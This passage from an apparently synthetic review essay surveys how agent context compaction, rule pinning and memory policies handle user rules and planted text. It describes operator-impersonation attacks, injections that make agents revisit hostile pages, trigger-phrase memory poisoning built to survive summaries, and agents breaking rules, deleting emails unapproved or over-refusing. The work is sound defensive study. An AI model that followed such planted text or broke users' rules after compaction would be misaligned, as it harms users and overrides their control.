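| Hierarchical summary | Summaries built up in layers | 36% | Whatever the summaries repeat |
| Model summary | One summary | 26% | Whatever the summary repeats |
| Head and tail | The oldest turn and the latest turns | 0% | Anything in the opening turn or read recently |

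Under recency truncation, which deletes the rule outright, agents took the prohibited action 38 percent of the time. That is roughly what one would expect from agents that had never seen the rule, since agents with no rule in Chen's main run took the action only 47 percent of the time.

The 0 percent for head and tail depends on the benchmark always stating the rule at the start. If a user adds a rule an hour into the session, it would end up in the middle of the history, which this policy cuts. Chen's advice to prefer this policy over pure recency truncation is still sensible, since people often state their conditions at the beginning.

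### Removing finished work first

A harness can also decide what to keep in context based on the purpose of each part of the history. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent marks the start and end of each piece of work and labels it as exploration (searching, reading files) or action (editing, writing). When the agent starts an action, it also names the explorations that the action relies on.

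Once the context exceeds its budget, ordinary code removes text without calling a model. It starts with the oldest finished action, because an action's effects, such as an edited file, remain outside the context. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. Within each piece of work, the code removes long search results before file contents and command output, and deletes the whole piece only if that isn't enough. It never removes the user's messages or anything before the agent's first mark. If only this protected text remains, the code stops, even if the context is still over budget.

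A rule that the user typed should therefore survive word for word, wherever in the session it appeared. The order of removal helps much less against planted text. Hostile web pages and files arrive during exploration, which this scheme removes last, so they may stay in the context longer than they would under recency truncation. After removing the details of an exploration, the harness keeps the agent's short description of what it learned, and a false claim could survive there just as it could in a summary. The harness will also never remove an attacker's notice that the user pastes in.

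Semenov and Dorofeev tested accuracy and cost but not security. With a budget of 80,000 tokens, an agent running GPT-5.4 worked through 89 terminal tasks in one session and got 68.25 percent right, compared with 68.40 percent when each task had a fresh session. This result doesn't show that the scheme keeps the important information, because the tasks were independent and an agent that forgot everything between them might have scored the same.

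In the same study, accuracy held up with a budget of about 50,000 tokens, but the agent reread parts of the code that the harness had removed from the context. This matters for security because an agent that rereads its sources can bring a hostile page back into the context after the harness has deleted it.

### Pinning the rules

Chen's own defense, Constraint Pinning, protects rules regardless of their position. The harness extracts each rule from the conversation and stores it in a separate buffer exempt from compaction. After every compaction, it inserts the rules word for word into the new context and checks that the resulting context still implies every pinned rule.

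No agent broke a pinned rule in Chen's main run, with or without an attack. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, which is less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens or more.

Pinning could also make agents refuse too much, so Chen gave three models seven permitted requests that resembled the forbidden ones, such as an email to an internal address or a purchase under the spending limit. With pinning, the agents completed 99 percent of them. When the rule was only in the uncompacted history, they completed 90 percent and refused the rest. Chen suggests that an explicit rule helps a model distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

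Placing the rule in system text that the harness preserves also reduced violations to zero, but this is possible only if whoever sets the rule controls the system text. A prompt that marked outside content as untrusted data left violations at 43 percent after ordinary compaction, compared with 40 percent with no defense. The prompt can't help here because it doesn't restore the missing rule.

Reinserting a rule doesn't correct a summary that misstates the job. That may be why the inbox-sorting agent described earlier still deleted some emails without approval after the researchers put the user's rule back in its context.

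### Where pinning fails

Chen then tried to defeat the defense, running 60 episodes per test. A notice in a tool result claiming that the policy had been withdrawn led to violations in only 2 percent of episodes after the harness summarised it. Hiding the relevant rule among 15 others caused no violations.

Impersonating the operator worked better. This attack places a fake policy update from the operator, meant to replace the pinned rules, in the recent, unsummarised part of the context. Agents then broke the rule in 17 percent of episodes. With an added statement that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules, the rate was 10 percent, but the difference is only about four episodes and could easily be chance.

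Operators sometimes change their rules, and if a change arrives as text in the context, the model has to decide whether the text really came from the operator. Chen concludes that a complete fix needs a channel outside the text, and leaves this as an open problem. One possibility is a settings page that only the operator can open. The harness would accept changes to pinned rules only from that page.

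Pinning also depends on extracting the right text. Chen acknowledges that it works only for rules the harness can quote, which excludes preferences the user never put into words. Pinning the wrong text may be worse than missing a rule. An extractor that looks for sentences that sound like rules could pick up an attacker's sentence, perhaps a false instruction to leave a certain folder alone. The harness would then exempt that sentence from compaction and reinsert it word for word for the rest of the session, preserving it better than any other policy would. To avoid this, the harness has to pin only text written by the user or operator, which it can identify from typed roles but not from the wording.

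### A similar defense with weaker results

Santos-Grueiro independently developed a comparable defense, SafeContext, described in an early version of *Ghost in the Context*. It sorts incoming text into policy and data before allocating context space, and reserves part of the budget for policy. When the context gets crowded, it adds short reminders near the final request. It then checks whether each rule still applies to the right person, action and object, since "don't delete this" no longer protects the intended file if "this" now refers to a different one.

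Pinning plus reminders produced small gains. Compared with plain truncation, they raised the share of answers that respected every applicable rule from about 3 percent to about 6 percent. Compared with a strong structured summary, they did not change that share, but the share of individual rules respected rose by about 6 percentage points. In a more realistic test of 72 prompts with tool outputs and execution logs, the agent committed a violation in 69 percent of prompts with truncation, 65 percent with the structured summary, and 64 percent with the summary and SafeContext together.

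These results don't show that pinning fails. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a context of only 260 tokens, which had to hold the rules, the history and the request. An answer also counted only if it followed all of its rules, whereas each of Chen's tasks has only one. The results do suggest that keeping a rule in the context has limited value if the model is poor at following rules.

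In the later version of the paper, Santos-Grueiro treats these results as diagnostic and turns to a problem that Chen's tests don't cover: the protected rules may not fit in the space reserved for them. He constructed 48 cases with varying numbers of rules. In 25 of them, a harness that inserted as many of the applicable rules as it could called the model with an incomplete set and gave no warning. When he made the harness check that the whole set fitted before calling the model, it stopped in all 25 cases. His more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, was no safer than this check, and its compact version stopped in two further cases where the plain text of the rules would have fitted.

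### Keeping rules outside the conversation

Agent makers and experienced users often recommend the simpler approach of keeping lasting rules somewhere compaction doesn't reach. Roo Code's *Why Your Agent Forgets Instructions After Context Condensing* (2025) describes a coding agent that follows the user's formatting rules until the tool condenses the conversation, and then stops. Dust's *Context compaction*, documentation for a platform on which companies build agents, warns that summaries can omit details. In Dust's product, users can still see the older messages after compaction, but the model no longer receives them in full. A user who scrolls up and sees their rule could wrongly assume that the agent still has it.

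Cloudflare's documentation for its agent tools describes a read-only block for the agent's identity and instructions. The harness adds this block to the system prompt, separately from the history it summarises. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, an independent user's guide, similarly recommends writing lasting rules in MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, because these files survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in the chat.

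These two arrangements differ in how easily an attacker can plant text in them. An attacker can't add anything to a block of instructions that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to. But OpenClaw's agent can edit its own files, so a hostile email could get it to save a false rule in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction. The attackers behind TrapDoor also planted instruction files directly. Cloudflare's system prompt can hold facts the agent has learned as well as fixed instructions, and a false fact saved there would also escape compaction.

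Reloading rules from a file therefore protects them only as well as the harness protects the file. The makers' guidance includes no measurements of how often reloaded rules prevent violations. The closest evidence is Chen's result for protected system text.

### How planted text outlasts a sliding window

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive truncation, which should otherwise remove hostile text because the harness eventually deletes everything. They built web agents with Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash that could search, read pages and run commands. In each experiment, the agents first did tasks that led them to a hostile page, then 20 rounds of unrelated, harmless tasks. An attack succeeded in a round if the agent carried out the attacker's command.

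One type of agent had a sliding-window memory, which adds new material and drops the oldest once it reaches a token limit. Four standard forms of prompt injection disappeared from this memory when the window filled up. The new attack survived because it included an instruction to revisit the hostile page before doing anything else. Each visit added a fresh copy of the text to the recent end of the window, so the text was present in every round even though the harness kept deleting old copies.

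The text persists only if the agent keeps reaching the attacker's page, a weakness the paper doesn't test. A harness that blocked the address would let the text expire normally, and repeated visits to one unfamiliar site should be easy to spot in a log.

The other type of agent stored its experience in a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved those closest in meaning to the current task. An instruction stored during a shopping task may not be retrieved when the user books a flight, so the attack wrapped the instruction in sentences on many different subjects. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for the standard injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious, although the copies made up less than a tenth of the database.

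In the paper's illustrations, a single visit to a medical forum or a coupon site infects an agent. Three hundred exposures is far more than that, and the paper's figures for the database don't show that one visit would be enough.

Yang, He and colleagues also tested three defensive prompts. One repeated the user's task after the retrieved text, one warned the model that someone might try to change its instructions, and one enclosed untrusted text in special symbols and told the model never to obey it. Each reduced the attack's success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60 percent. In the published prompt, the special symbols enclose the web page but not the retrieved memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the harness marks memories too.

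### Whether a summary filters out the attack

Summarising was much more effective than any of these prompts. When the agent stored its raw history, the attack succeeded in about 77 percent of rounds. When it stored a written reflection on each session, the rate fell to about 12 percent, and when it stored refined lessons, to between 3 and 15 percent. Yang, He and colleagues object that this isn't a valid defense, since even at a 15 percent success rate some malicious commands become permanent rules. They are right that some do, but a policy that stops at least four fifths of the attacks is still worth using alongside others.

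This benefit probably arises for the same reason that summarisers lose the user's rules. They tend to drop standing instructions that have little to do with the task, and the attack's text was a long set of commands unrelated to anything the user had asked for. An attacker can do better by writing something short that looks like a useful fact. All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested in MemoryDojo were susceptible to poisoning, including those that process text before storing it by extracting facts or linking and revising notes.

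A second paper called *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the benchmark of that name, describes an attack designed to survive rewriting. The attacker plants a false statement that takes effect when a later request contains a trigger phrase. Because summarisers usually copy names exactly, the attacker searches for a trigger that looks like a name. The attacker also words the statement so that the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, which makes the memory system more likely to store them as one entry. The attack succeeded in up to 95 percent of cases, though it works only if the trigger appears in a later session. The attacker might arrange that by putting the phrase in a document the user will ask the agent to read.

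Summarisation therefore works fairly well against clumsy injections but poorly against text written to survive it. It also loses real rules, so a developer who relies on it would need to pin those rules separately.

### Expiry dates and forgetting

An expiry date on every memory limits how long a planted entry can last, provided the agent doesn't copy it. Suppose each entry expires after $L$ sessions, and in each session there is a probability $q$ that the agent acts on the planted entry and stores a new one with the same content. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the original expires without leaving a copy is

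$$(1-q)^L.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $L = 30$, this chance is about 4 percent, so the planted text almost always outlives its first expiry date. Cutting the limit to five sessions raises it to 59 percent, but the agent would forget the user's real preferences just as quickly. A harness could instead give each new entry the expiry date of the entry it came from, which requires recording each entry's source.

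Deleting only unused entries, as GitHub does after 28 days, keeps the useful ones. But it does little against the poisoned entries that cause damage, because the agent keeps using them.

Direct tests of forgetting are scarce. The *MemPoison* benchmark lists decay over time among the strategies that future work could add.

A harness can also forget selectively. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes DREAM, a method that probes the memory to expose suspicious entries and gradually weakens them while reinforcing harmless ones. Unlike an expiry date, this doesn't remove a memory just because it is old, but its effectiveness depends on how well the harness can identify suspicious memories.

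*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested a memory that scores its entries, prioritizes the valuable ones, and folds away or suppresses the rest. Of the 1,118 entries in the test, 409 were poisoned. The complete system reduced the poison's persistence to 0.9 percent, compared with 100 percent without the component that folds and suppresses entries. Yet attacks on the complete system still succeeded 41.9 percent of the time. The poison may have done its harm before the system suppressed it, or the few poisoned entries that the agent retrieved may have been enough. A developer who measured only how much planted text remained in memory would therefore have greatly overestimated the system's safety.
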